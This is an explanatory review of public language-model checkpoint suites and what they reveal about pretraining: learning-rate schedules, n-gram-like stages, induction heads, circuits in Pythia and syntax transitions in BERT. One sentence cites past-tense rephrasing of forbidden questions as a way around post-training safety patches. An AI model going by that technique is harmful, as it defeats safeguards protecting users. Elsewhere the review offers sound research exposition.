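# What open checkpoint suites show about how language models develop during pretraining

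## What checkpoint suites are and what each one contains

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. It gains most of its ability in pretraining, a long first round of training on a very large body of text. During pretraining, developers save a copy of the network's weights at intervals, and each copy is called a checkpoint. Most developers publish only the last checkpoint, but a few publish many, usually with the training data and code. Such a release is called a checkpoint suite. Researchers use suites to find out when a model acquired an ability, whether the change was gradual or sudden, and whether the model would develop the same way if the training were repeated.

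### The vocabulary of a training run

Pretraining works on tokens, the words and word fragments into which a tokenizer cuts text. At each position the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next, averaged over positions. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens has a loss of ln 50,000, about 10.8; one that always gives the right token a probability of one in ten has a loss of 2.3. (BERT, an older model with a suite of its own, fills in masked tokens inside a passage instead of predicting the next one.)

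The weights, or parameters, are the network's adjustable numbers, and a "7B" model has about seven billion of them. In each training step, the program takes a batch of text sequences, computes the loss, and calculates the gradient for each weight, which is how the loss would change if that weight changed. It then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest version, the new weight equals the old weight minus the learning rate times the gradient. Most of the suites use Adam or a variant of it, which rescales each gradient by its recent history, but the learning rate still sets how much the weights change per step.

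Developers vary the learning rate over the run. They raise it from near zero during warm-up, because large early updates can destabilise a fresh network, and lower it again later, which is called decay. For Amber, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *LLM360*, used 2,000 steps of warm-up to a peak of 3 × 10⁻⁴ and then a cosine decay to a tenth of that:

$$\eta(t) = \eta_{\min} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\eta_{\max}-\eta_{\min})\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi\,(t-w)}{T-w}\right)$$

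Here *t* is the step, *w* the number of warm-up steps and *T* the last step. Halfway through the decay, the rate is 1.65 × 10⁻⁴. A checkpoint from that point therefore differs from the final model of a run half as long, which would already have completed its own decay. This matters when comparing checkpoints across runs.

The last term is the seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices of initial weights, data order, or both. Runs that start from the same weights can still differ. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) repeated the opening of one of its runs from the same initial weights, and the copy differs slightly from the original because large training jobs are not deterministic, according to the model card of *OLMo-2-0425-1B-early-training*.

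### Why the last checkpoint is not enough

A model's final weights don't show how it developed during training. Liu and colleagues ran four benchmarks on all 360 checkpoints of Amber. Scores on HellaSwag and ARC rose throughout. The score on MMLU, a set of exam questions, fell before it rose, and the score on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, seemed to drift down. Testing only the finished model would have missed these changes.

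A separate difficulty is that results can depend on chance in a training run. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish an artifact, meaning a single trained model, from the procedure that made it, meaning the architecture, data, initialisation method and loss function. Repeated runs are needed to tell which results come from BERT's design and which from chance in a single run, but most published results on BERT came from a handful of released models.

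Biderman, Khan and colleagues made the general case for studying training in *Position* (June 2026). They observe that when a model behaves badly, developers usually patch it afterwards with further tuning or filters. These patches break easily, and rephrasing a forbidden question in the past tense can be enough to get around them. An explanation of why one finished model gave one answer covers only that set of weights, whereas an account of the training process would apply to every model the process produces. They propose to measure progress by three abilities of increasing difficulty: predicting a property of a model before its run ends, intervening during the run, and designing a procedure to produce the property intentionally. So far, researchers routinely predict only the loss. They also concede that a curve fitted to past runs can predict well without explaining why.

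How much we can learn from this programme depends on whether training follows regular paths. If every run developed in its own way, we could infer little about one run from another. Outsiders can use the public suites to examine how regular training is.

### The suites

A suite is most useful for comparing whatever its developers chose to vary, and three groups varied the random seed. Sellam and colleagues, at Google, trained BERT-Base 25 times and released 28 intermediate checkpoints for five of the runs. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (Stanford CRFM, 2021) trained two sizes of GPT-2 with five seeds each in a project called Mistral, which is unrelated to the French company. Its checkpoints are very frequent early in training, starting with one every ten steps, according to the schedule in the project's code repository, *Mistral*. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci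 and colleagues (2025) added 45 runs to the older Pythia suite, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes and about 7,000 checkpoints in total. Each new seed changes both the initial weights and which data goes into each batch, so the 45 runs alone do not show which of the two causes a given difference. Above 410 million parameters, the public suites mostly offer a single run per size. Another group trained ten Llama-2-7B models with different seeds but, according to van der Wal and colleagues, never released the checkpoints.

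For *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes on the Pile, a public collection of English text, using the same data in the same order. They then trained all eight sizes again on a copy without near-duplicates. Within either set, a difference between two sizes cannot come from the data, but it could still come from the learning rate, whose peak falls from 0.001 in the 70M model to 0.00012 in the 12B. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, allows the same kind of comparison at far larger scale. Four of its six models share one corpus of 22 trillion tokens and one training recipe, and two pairs among those four saw identical batches.

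The remaining suites record single long runs closer to current practice. Besides Amber, the LLM360 project released K2-65B, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2025, *LLM360 K2*). The project saved 380 checkpoints but uploaded only 140, because each one takes up more than 100 gigabytes. It also published separate checkpoints from the steps after two serious loss spikes. Ai2's series is described in *OLMo* (2024), *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). The Swiss project Apertus trained its models on text from 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the text not in English (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025, *Apertus*).

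| Suite | Sizes | Tokens | Seeds | Checkpoint schedule | Learning-rate schedule | Data and logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs (2021) | 110M | about 262B | 25 | for 5 runs, 28 each: every 20,000 steps to 200,000, then every 100,000 | 10,000 steps of warm-up, linear decay | named corpora, public code |
| Stanford GPT-2 runs (2021) | 124M, 355M | 400,000 steps on OpenWebText | 5 per size | about 610: every 10 steps to 100, every 50 to 2,000, every 100 to 20,000, then every 1,000 | warm-up, gradual decay | both public, failed runs included |
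| Pythia (2023) | 8 sizes, 70M to 12B | 300B | 1 | 154: step 0, powers of two to 512, then every 1,000 | warm-up, cosine decay | data in training order, evaluation scores |
| PolyPythias (2025) | 5 sizes, 14M to 410M | 300B | 9 new per size | as Pythia | as Pythia | data in each seed's order |
| LLM360 Amber (2023) | 6.7B | 1.26T | 1 | 360, one per 3.5B tokens | 2,000 steps of warm-up, cosine decay | both public |
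| LLM360 K2-65B (2025) | 65B | 1.4T, then 69B with longer texts | 1 | 140 public: 120 in the main part, 20 in the second | warm-up and cosine decay, then linear decay to zero | both public |
| OLMo 1 (2024) | 1B, 7B | at least 2T | 1, plus a "twin" 7B run | 500+, every 1,000 steps | warm-up, linear decay | both public |
| OLMo 2 (2024–25) | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | 4T to 6.6T | 1 | thousands across the family | 2,000 steps of warm-up, cosine decay, then linear decay to zero | both public |
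| OLMo 2 1B early training | 1B | 78B | 1, from the official run's initial weights | every 1,000 steps to 37,000 | opening of the 1B schedule | data as OLMo 2 |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | 7B, 32B | 5.9T and 5.5T, then 150B to 200B | 1 | all intermediate checkpoints, mostly at multiples of 1,000 steps | warm-up and decay, then two shorter parts | both public |
| Apertus (2025) | 8B, 70B | 15T | 1 | intermediate and final checkpoints | warm-up, long constant stretch, decay | code and scripts that rebuild the data |
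| K2-Horizon (November 2026) | 6 sizes, 0.9B to 375B | 5T to 22T | 1 | 380 in all, 36 to 70 per model, post-training included | constant after warm-up; cosine decay in the 0.9B only | both public |

Two other suites vary factors that these suites hold fixed. *Gemstones* contains more than 4,000 checkpoints from models with up to 2 billion parameters that vary in width, depth and learning rate. LAION's *OPEN-SCI-REF 0.01* contains models of four sizes, from 130M to 1.7B parameters, trained separately on each of eight datasets, so readers can distinguish the effects of data from those of scale.

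For some entries in the table, the checkpoints lead up to a model that was made by averaging others, so no single sequence of updates produced it. The final OLMo 2 7B is one example. Walsh and colleagues trained the pretrained model three separate times on 50 billion selected tokens, in a different order each time, and averaged the three results. K2-Horizon uses an average in the middle of its recipe. Its larger models finish pretraining at their peak learning rate, and the next part of training starts from the mean of the last few checkpoints, which takes the place of an immediate learning rate decay.

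The gaps between checkpoints differ even more than the models do. Pythia has eleven checkpoints before step 1,000, while the first MultiBERTs checkpoint after the start of training comes at step 20,000. The K2-Horizon 7B model was pretrained on 21.9 trillion tokens and has 70 public checkpoints. Even if all 70 came from pretraining, the average gap would be about 313 billion tokens, more than an entire Pythia run. Checkpoints this far apart can't show the course of a change that begins and ends between them. Ai2 made the OLMo 2 1B early-training release to fill a similar gap in the official repository, which has only steps 0, 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 in common with it.

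### From steps to tokens

Papers date events sometimes by step and sometimes by tokens seen. The conversion is a multiplication:

tokens seen = steps × sequences per batch × tokens per sequence

A Pythia batch holds 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens per step. A model has therefore trained on about 2.1 billion tokens by step 1,000 and 299.9 billion by the last step, 143,000. Biderman and colleagues used this batch size for every model in the suite, so the 70M-parameter and 12B-parameter models have trained on the same amount of text at any given step.

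That convenience is unusual. OLMo 2 7B also uses 1,024 sequences per batch, but each has 4,096 tokens, so a step covers 4,194,304 tokens. Its pretraining ends at step 928,646, the last pretraining checkpoint that *How2Everything* (2026) evaluates. That makes 3.895 trillion tokens in total, consistent with the 3.90 trillion that Walsh and colleagues report. OLMo 2 1B has a smaller batch, and its model card puts step 10,000 at 21 billion tokens, the same rate as Pythia's. For Olmo 3, *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) puts both step 2,000 of the 7B model and step 1,000 of the 32B at about 8.4 billion tokens. "Step 1,000" can therefore mean 2.1 billion tokens in Pythia, 4.2 billion in OLMo 2 7B, 8.4 billion in Olmo 3 32B and 19.9 billion in most of K2-Horizon.

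Step counts can also restart partway through training. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists a step 1,000 for each of the three parts of Olmo 3's base training, and the largest K2-Horizon model has separate step counts for the two parts of its pretraining. Even token counts are only roughly comparable between suites, because a tokenizer with a small vocabulary splits the same text into more tokens. Two models of different sizes are also not equally far along in training at the same token count, because the smaller one has seen more tokens per parameter.

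### Three meanings of "stage"

Developers call the planned parts of a training recipe stages. In OLMo 2, "stage 1" is pretraining on mostly web text, and "stage 2" is mid-training, a shorter part with selected data and a falling learning rate. Researchers who study checkpoints use "stage" or "phase" to mean a stretch of training, found by measurement, in which a chosen quantity follows one pattern. They measure three kinds of quantity.

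Some stages are stages in behaviour. To find them a researcher needs only the model's inputs and outputs, such as its accuracy on a test or how closely its predictions match simple word counts. Others are stages in internal structure, and concern what goes on between input and output. A common tool is the probe, a small classifier that tries to recover a property such as part of speech from the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that its layers compute for each token. The third kind comes from statistics of the weights, without running any text through the model. van der Wal and colleagues summarise each checkpoint's weights in this way and let a statistical model sort the checkpoints into a small number of states, which gives a training map. (Those states are also "hidden", but only in the sense that nobody observes them directly.)

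A boundary of one kind does not imply a boundary of another. For instance, in networks that normalise their activations, multiplying certain weights by a constant leaves every output unchanged, so a shift in the size of the weights may not change the network's behaviour.

In PolyPythias, the first two kinds of measure change at different times within the same runs. Van der Wal and colleagues measured how far a checkpoint's multiple-choice answers agreed with those of the final checkpoint, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Agreement rose to about 0.5 by step 1,000, stayed level until about step 10,000, and then rose until the end of training. The probe scores, by contrast, began to improve around step 1,000, climbed quickly until step 10,000 and then, for most tasks, held steady except in the smaller models.

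## From word frequency to longer contexts: predictions in Pythia, GPT-2, Mamba and RWKV runs

Early in pretraining, a language model's predictions resemble overall word frequencies. Later they come closest to predictions based on counts of word pairs, and then of longer sequences. Several groups have found this order by looking only at outputs, so it describes stages in the model's behaviour, and it is less clear what the model is computing when its predictions match the counts.

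### Predicting a word from counts

An n-gram is a sequence of n words, and an n-gram model predicts the next word from how often such sequences occur in a body of text. A word's unigram probability is its share of all the words in the text. Its bigram probability depends on the word before it, its trigram probability on the two words before it, and so on.

Take an invented corpus of one million words. "Tea" occurs 200 times, "of" 30,000 times and "of tea" 60 times, while "cup of" occurs 50 times and "cup of tea" 30 times. The probability that "tea" follows "cup of" is then:

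- unigram: 200 / 1,000,000 = 0.0002
- bigram: 60 / 30,000 = 0.002
- trigram: 30 / 50 = 0.6

Many longer sequences never occur, even in a large corpus. If "chipped cup of tea" is missing from this one, a four-word count would give "tea" a probability of zero after "chipped cup of". Researchers avoid this by backing off to a shorter sequence. In Stupid Backoff, they multiply the estimate by 0.4 for each word of context they drop. Dropping "chipped" leaves "cup of", where the estimate for "tea" is 0.6, so the result is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

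There are two common ways to compare a model with such counts. One is to take the probability that the model gave to each of many thousands of words, take the logarithm, and correlate the results with the logarithms of the n-gram probabilities. The other is to compare the full distributions over the vocabulary with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_w P(w)\,\log_2\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

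Here *P* is the n-gram distribution and *Q* is the model's, and the divergence is zero when they are identical. Correlation is a looser measure of agreement, because it could still be perfect if the model's log-probabilities were only half as spread out as the n-gram model's. The divergence would not be zero in that case.

It makes sense to expect models to learn word frequency first. As Trott explains in *How a model got its weights*, a model that has learned nothing else about language does best by giving common words a high probability and rare words a low one. Unigram frequencies give the lowest average loss of any predictions that ignore the context, and bigram frequencies give the lowest of any that use only the preceding word. This doesn't guarantee that training will pass close to either.

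### Evidence from GPT-2 and Pythia

For *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Chang and Bergen (2021) trained a GPT-2, a BERT and two LSTMs (an older design that reads text one token at a time) and measured KL divergences at about 200 points in training. All four models moved towards the unigram distribution and then away from it. This happened even for words such as "lollipop", which are so rare that predicting them by frequency is worse than guessing at random.

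Any model that gets better at predicting real text will come closer to that text's word frequencies, but this improvement alone would not make it diverge from them again, so the later move away is important to the argument. The bigram result is harder to interpret because the unigram and bigram distributions overlap. According to Chang and Bergen, this overlap accounts for most of the models' early approach to the bigram distribution. However, the models continued to approach the bigram distribution after they had begun to move away from the unigram distribution, and only later moved away from both.

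Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, extended the comparison to sequences of up to five words. They trained a 124M-parameter GPT-2 with five seeds, saved 222 checkpoints per run, and measured the predictions on one million tokens of unseen text. The predictions correlated most strongly with unigrams near step 1,000, and the correlations with 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-grams peaked later, in that order. The five runs' predictions were most alike at almost exactly the point where they most closely matched word frequency.

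The generated text changed in a similar way. At step 100, 99.8% of the tokens in the models' continuations were "the", a comma or a full stop. By step 1,000, the models were repeating short common phrases, and 86.5% of the continuations contained "of the first". By step 10,000, most continuations were coherent sentences.

These studies compared models with counts on ordinary text, where short and long patterns occur together. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) separated the two kinds of pattern by generating artificial text. They counted unigrams and bigrams in the Pile, Pythia's training corpus, and sampled random sequences from those counts. In the bigram text, each token depends only on the one before it. A model that predicts from bigrams should do as well as possible on this text, while a model that uses longer patterns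 will predict ones the text doesn't contain.

Belrose and colleagues then measured the loss on this text for checkpoints of Pythia models with 14M to 12B parameters. The loss on unigram and bigram text fell to a low point between steps 64 and 256, rose until about step 1,000, and then fell again. The low point came earlier for unigrams. For 3-gram text, the loss levelled off at about the same time but did not rise.

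They attribute the second fall to in-context learning, meaning that the model picks up the statistics of the passage it is given. If so, its predictions should improve as the passage goes on. In Pythia-12B, this happened to some extent by step 1,000 for unigram text and after step 8,000 for bigram text. A low loss on bigram text late in training therefore doesn't mean the model has gone back to simple bigram prediction. In the smaller models, the loss began to rise again later in training.

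The pattern hardly changed across the nine extra seeds at 14M, 70M and 160M parameters or the four at 410M. Belrose and colleagues retrained the 14M and 70M models with a much longer warm-up of 14,300 steps, but this had no consistent effect on the shape of the curves.

They also offer a mathematical reason for the order. They write the expected loss as a sum of terms, one for each statistical moment of the data (the mean, the covariance and so on), and argue informally that the low-order terms generally matter first. They prove that n-gram frequencies are the moments of text when each token is written as a vector with a single one and zeros elsewhere, which connects n-grams to the theory.

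### A test across architectures

Most of these models were transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to draw directly on every earlier token. To test whether the order depends on that design, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, trained the 18 Parc models, of which six are transformers, six use Mamba and six use RWKV. Mamba and RWKV instead carry information forward in a running summary of fixed size. For each of six seeds, one model of each type was trained on the same sequences at the same steps. The analysis covered 1,418 checkpoints from the Parc models and two existing suites.

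| Models | Architecture | Sizes | Runs per size | Training text | Tokens per step | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia and PolyPythias | transformer | 10 sizes, 14M to 12B | 10 up to 410M, 1 above | the Pile | 2.1M | 143,000 |
| Stanford GPT-2 | transformer | small, medium | 4 | OpenWebText | 0.5M | 400,000 |
| Parc-Pythia | transformer | 160M | 6 | OpenWebText | 0.5M | 4,000 |
| Parc-Mamba | Mamba | 130M | 6 | OpenWebText | 0.5M | 4,000 |
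| Parc-RWKV | RWKV | 169M | 6 | OpenWebText | 0.5M | 4,000 |

The test items were 77,999 English words, each in a sentence from the web. Michaelov and colleagues removed every sentence that appeared in either training corpus, so no model could have memorised one. For each word, they computed unigram to 5-gram probabilities from the model's training corpus. They also used published word vectors to measure how close the word was in meaning to its context.

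In every group of models, the correlations peaked earlier for smaller n. As the match with longer sequences improved, the match with shorter ones declined, especially in the larger models. From step 80 onwards, the predictions of any two Parc models correlated at 0.93 or more, even across architectures. Some of this agreement is unsurprising because the models had the same tokenizer and training text, and any two models that follow word frequency will agree with each other.

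The timing was less regular than the order. Larger Pythia models generally went through the stages earlier than smaller ones, but the reverse was true of the two GPT-2 sizes. The models trained on OpenWebText generally needed fewer steps than Pythia, although each of their steps covered only a quarter as many tokens, so the number of tokens seen can't determine the timing. The GPT-2 runs of Chang and colleagues support this, since their predictions were closest to word frequency after only about 33 million tokens, which Pythia reaches by step 16.

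Even within Pythia, the timing of bigram-like prediction depends on how it is measured. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) reports that the correlation with bigrams and trigrams peaks around step 1,000. Yet the loss on artificial bigram text reaches its temporary high at about the same time, probably because the two tests measure different things. A model can rank real words much as bigram counts do while also responding to longer patterns, which would hurt it on text that has none. The peak's timing is also uncertain because Michaelov and colleagues evaluated Pythia at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000 with nothing in between, so they could place a peak near step 1,000 only to within about a factor of two.

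### Where the 98% comes from

Michaelov and colleagues report that simple heuristics explain up to 98% of the variance in the models' predictions. The figure comes from their second experiment, which dealt with a weakness in the first. The heuristics overlap: a common word tends to have a high 5-gram probability as well, and one of their two measures of similarity in meaning correlated with word frequency at 0.67 to 0.69. A rising correlation with one heuristic might therefore be a side effect of another. To separate them, the researchers fitted a linear regression at each checkpoint:

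$$\log p_{\text{model}} \approx b_0 + b_1 \log p_{\text{unigram}} + b_2 \log p_{\text{5-gram}} + b_3\,\text{similarity}$$

Each coefficient estimates the effect of one heuristic with the other two held constant. At first the unigram coefficient rose steeply from about zero, while the 5-gram coefficient dipped slightly below zero. The unigram coefficient then fell as the 5-gram coefficient rose, and after that both changed more slowly. Similarity in meaning had its own effect from early in training. Word counts from the other corpus gave almost the same pattern, which suggests that the models were matching the statistics of English in general more than the peculiarities of one dataset.

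The regression fitted best when the unigram coefficient peaked, explaining between 86% and 98% of the variance, depending on the model. At that point, the models had learned little beyond which words are common. The fit then fell sharply. It levelled off in models below about half a billion parameters and dropped furthest in the largest Pythia models, though it stayed above 50%. These larger models were ahead on standard benchmarks by then, and Michaelov and colleagues suggest that their predictions had come to reflect more complex cues.

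The second experiment supports a shift from word frequency to longer contexts, but it can't confirm every step of the sequence. The regression leaves out 2-, 3- and 4-grams, so the only evidence for the order of their peaks is the simple correlations. The "5-gram" probability is also partly based on shorter sequences, because backoff used them when a five-word sequence never occurred in the corpus. The unigram coefficient remained positive throughout, so the models gave common words higher probabilities than the 5-gram counts alone would predict.

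### Matching counts and computing them

None of this shows that a model stores or computes n-grams. It might give "tea" a high probability after "cup of" because it has learned that phrase, or because it has learned what people put in cups. Chang and colleagues note that their own measure, surprisal (the negative log-probability of a word), can be the same at different times even if the model uses different internal strategies. The tests on artificial text provide stronger evidence, because Belrose and colleagues removed the longer patterns and found that early checkpoints still predicted the text well. In image experiments, they also swapped the low-order statistics of one class for those of another, and networks early in training often classified the altered images as the new class. They did not run an equivalent test on text.

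Direct evidence that models compute n-gram statistics has to come from inside the network. Michaelov and colleagues cite studies that found neurons dedicated to particular n-grams in Meta's OPT models and bigram circuits in Pythia. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) reports that in Pythia models from 1B to 12B, the match with n-gram statistics peaks late in the stage when internal representations expand. These findings make it plausible that n-gram computation accounts for part of the match, but not that it accounts for half or more of the variance.

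The choice of test words also limits the result. Each was a single token in every model's vocabulary, which favours common words, and the sentences contained no capitalised words after the first, which excludes most names. The Mamba and RWKV results are further limited because those runs ended after 4,000 steps, or about 2.1 billion tokens. That was long enough to see the order of the peaks, but not whether these architectures would later behave like Pythia, which trained on over 140 times as much text.

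### Mandarin and the newer suites

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, provide a partial test outside English. They trained Chinese versions of Pythia at five sizes, from 14M to 1.4B parameters, on 30 billion tokens, and evaluated 40 checkpoints of each. For words split into several tokens, they summed the tokens' surprisals. On all three Mandarin test sets, the models' predictions moved away from n-gram statistics after early training. In the 1.4B model, the correlation with trigrams ended 0.19 below its peak on a novel and on news reports, and 0.32 below on encyclopedic text. The study does not establish the order in which the n-gram correlations peak in Mandarin, because its n-gram analysis concentrates on this decline and its n-gram counts came from Wikipedia instead of the training data.

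Zhu and colleagues mainly studied whether a model's surprisal predicts how long people look at Mandarin words, and how that changes with model size and training. They also tested Michaelov and Levy's proposal that reading time depends largely on short-range word statistics. Michaelov and Levy based this on results in English, where Pythia's surprisal correlates best with how long people look at each word at about the point when the model most resembles an n-gram model. The Mandarin results fit the proposal only in part. The trigram correlation fell by the same amount on the novel and the news reports, but the 1.4B model's usefulness for predicting reading times fell by 24% to 41% on the news and by only 1% to 3% on the novel.

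It is still unclear whether the order holds in today's longer training runs. Neither Belrose and colleagues nor Michaelov and colleagues tested OLMo, K2 or Apertus. Michaelov and Levy took word counts from the OLMo 2 training corpus but followed Pythia models through training. The public checkpoints may also start too late. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* reports that Olmo 3 has none from around the first 100 million tokens, when Pythia begins to learn word forms. By step 1,000, the 7B model had already trained on about 4.2 billion tokens, twice as many as Pythia had when its match with bigrams and trigrams peaked. A retest on these checkpoints could probably track the decline in the match with short sequences but would likely miss the earlier peaks.

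## Induction heads, other circuits and a temporary error on repeated names

N-gram comparisons use only a model's outputs, but other researchers have looked inside checkpoints from the same early period. In Pythia models of very different sizes, components that copy, compare and suppress earlier words form between about 2 and 10 billion tokens of training. During part of that time, the models do worse than guessing on a simple question about names, though the finished models' answers show no sign of this error.

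### How an induction head works

A transformer keeps a hidden state for every token of its input and updates it layer by layer. A layer usually contains several attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token's state separately. Each head compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier token. It then combines the earlier tokens' value vectors, giving more weight to those whose keys better match the query, and adds the result to the current state. After the last layer, the model computes a score called a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable it is as the next token.

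An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts what followed it then. Suppose the text so far is "Ada Quill laughed. Ada", with one token per word:

1. In an early layer, one head adds information about the preceding token to each state. The state at "Quill" now indicates that "Ada" came before it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Ada" looks for a state that carries this information, and attends to "Quill".
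3. The induction head raises the logit of "Quill".

The model need not have seen "Ada Quill" in training, so this differs from predicting with stored word counts. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) therefore tested heads on repeated sequences of random tokens. It counted a head as an induction head if the head attended to the token that induction would predict and raised that token's logit. The mechanism needs one head to use the output of a head in an earlier layer, so an ordinary single-layer transformer cannot have it.

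### Abrupt formation after about 2.5 billion tokens

The claim that induction heads form suddenly also comes from Olsson and colleagues, who followed 34 transformers through training at Anthropic. They measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a passage, since a model that uses context well should predict the later token better. The difference was below 0.15 at first, rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. Induction heads appeared in the same window, and the overall loss curve had a small bump. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

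On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, for example, the models became much better during the window at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

To test whether induction heads cause the improvement in in-context learning, Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that each token's key could include part of the previous token's key, which lets a single head do induction. One-layer models then showed the improvement, and deeper models showed it earlier. Removing the induction heads from small models without feed-forward blocks eliminated almost all of their in-context learning. The evidence for large models is weaker because it is mostly correlational, with only 15 checkpoints per model. Some broader change, such as layers starting to build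 on each other's output, could have produced both the induction heads and the improvement. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports the same timing in small transformers trained on an artificial labelling task. The models first chose at random between the two labels in the context, and then their loss dropped suddenly to almost zero as induction heads formed.

These were not public suites. Van der Wal and colleagues point out that the 2.5-billion-token mark corresponds to about step 1,000 in Pythia. The window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens covers steps 1,192 to 2,384, and Pythia has only one checkpoint in that range, at step 2,000. Researchers can use the suite to confirm roughly when induction heads form, but it is a poor test of how abruptly they form.

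### Circuits in Pythia

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) looks for whole circuits, which are small parts of the network that each account for the model's behaviour on one task. The best understood of its tasks is indirect object identification, in which the model has to complete a sentence such as "After Mary and John walked to the park, John gave a drink to". The right next word is "Mary", the name that occurs only once.

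To test a candidate circuit, the researchers ran the model on the normal sentence but fed every connection outside the circuit with activations from a misleading one, in which Mary gives the drink. If the model still answered "Mary", the circuit was enough to explain the answer. At each of Pythia's 154 checkpoints, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. They did this for models from 70M to 2.8B parameters, on this task and three others: choosing a pronoun that fits a name, matching a verb to its subject, and completing a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

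They then tracked four kinds of attention head within the circuits for names and years:

| Kind of head | What it does | When it appears in Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | predicts what followed the current token last time | soon after 2 billion tokens in most models |
| Successor | raises the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday" | at about the same time |
| Name-mover | attends to the correct name and copies it to the output | 2 to 8 billion tokens |
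| Copy-suppression | lowers the logit of an earlier word that the model is already inclined to repeat | in the same period, at varying speed |

The models improved at each task as the relevant heads appeared or just afterwards. On the name task, the models from 410M to 2.8B learned fastest, while the larger 6.9B and 12B models learned only about as fast as the 160M model. Tigges and colleagues suggest that the speed at which these heads can form may limit how fast a model learns the task.

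Individual heads continued to change function after a circuit had formed. In Pythia-160M, head 6 in layer 4 became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at 30 billion. The model's main successor head lost that function near the end of training, as a head in the last layer gained it. Performance on the tasks stayed about the same.

Tigges and colleagues wanted to find out whether the method had changed along with the heads, so they first worked out how the finished 160M model does the name task. Induction heads detect that "John" occurs twice, and S-inhibition heads use this to steer the name-movers away from "John". The name-movers then copy "Mary" to the output, while copy-suppression heads make "John" a less likely output. The researchers then measured, at successive checkpoints, how much of the effect at each step came from heads of the expected kind.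 The share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that produce the final answer. It did not shift sharply when individual heads changed roles, and the results were similar in models up to 2.8B.

This is good evidence that the division of labour lasted, but only for one simple task in one family of models. The measurements began once all the expected kinds of head were present, so they don't cover what the model did before then. The known heads' share was also just above 50%, so they may leave much unexplained.

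### The syntax transition in BERT

A structure and an ability can appear together without the ability depending on the structure. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) tested for such a dependence by intervening during training. It studied attention heads in BERT that specialise in grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its object. It measured this specialisation by taking the best head for each relation and counting how often the word that head attended to most was the correct grammatical partner.

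They trained their own BERT-Base models with three seeds, using nearly the same setup as the MultiBERTs, and analysed the first 300,000 steps. In all three runs, the loss fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. The attention measure jumped at the start of this drop. Scores on BLiMP, a test in which the model must rate a grammatical sentence above an ungrammatical one, began to climb shortly afterwards. Chen and colleagues date each change by finding the step *t* at which the curve *f* bends upwards most sharply, looking a distance Δ to either side:

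$$\operatorname{break}(f,\Delta)=\arg\max_t\;\big[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)\big]-\big[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)\big]$$

This formula always returns a step, even for a smooth curve, so the evidence that the change was abrupt comes from the shape of the curves. Chen and colleagues also report similar trajectories in the released MultiBERTs, which have checkpoints at steps 20,000 and 40,000 but none between, so they can't show the order of two changes within that interval.

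The researchers intervened by adding a term to the loss that penalised strong attention between grammatically related words. When the penalty applied throughout training, neither jump clearly appeared. After 100,000 steps, these models scored 67% on BLiMP, compared with 74% for ordinary training and 50% for guessing. Rewarding such attention instead left the BLiMP score at 74% but worsened the loss from 1.77 to 2.39. Applying the penalty for only the first 3,000 steps gave the best loss, 1.75, but this small advantage faded with longer training.

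Chen and colleagues conclude that the attention pattern is necessary for complex grammar. Their experiment supports a causal link, because blocking the pattern prevented the later rise in grammar scores. But the models still scored 67%, so they learned a good deal of grammar without it, and the penalty may have disturbed other useful attention between the same words. Across the ordinary runs with different seeds, models with stronger syntactic attention were not better at grammar.

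### A below-chance period on the name task

In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) return to the name task in Pythia and examine the period before the circuit settles. They compare the two names by their logits at the end of the prompt:

logit difference = logit of the correct name − logit of the repeated name

Accuracy is the share of prompts for which this difference is positive, so random guessing gives 50%. Pythia 160M's accuracy began near 50%, fell to 31.7% at step 2,000 and later rose to almost 100%. At its lowest point, the average logit difference was −0.753, which corresponds to "John" being about twice as probable as "Mary".

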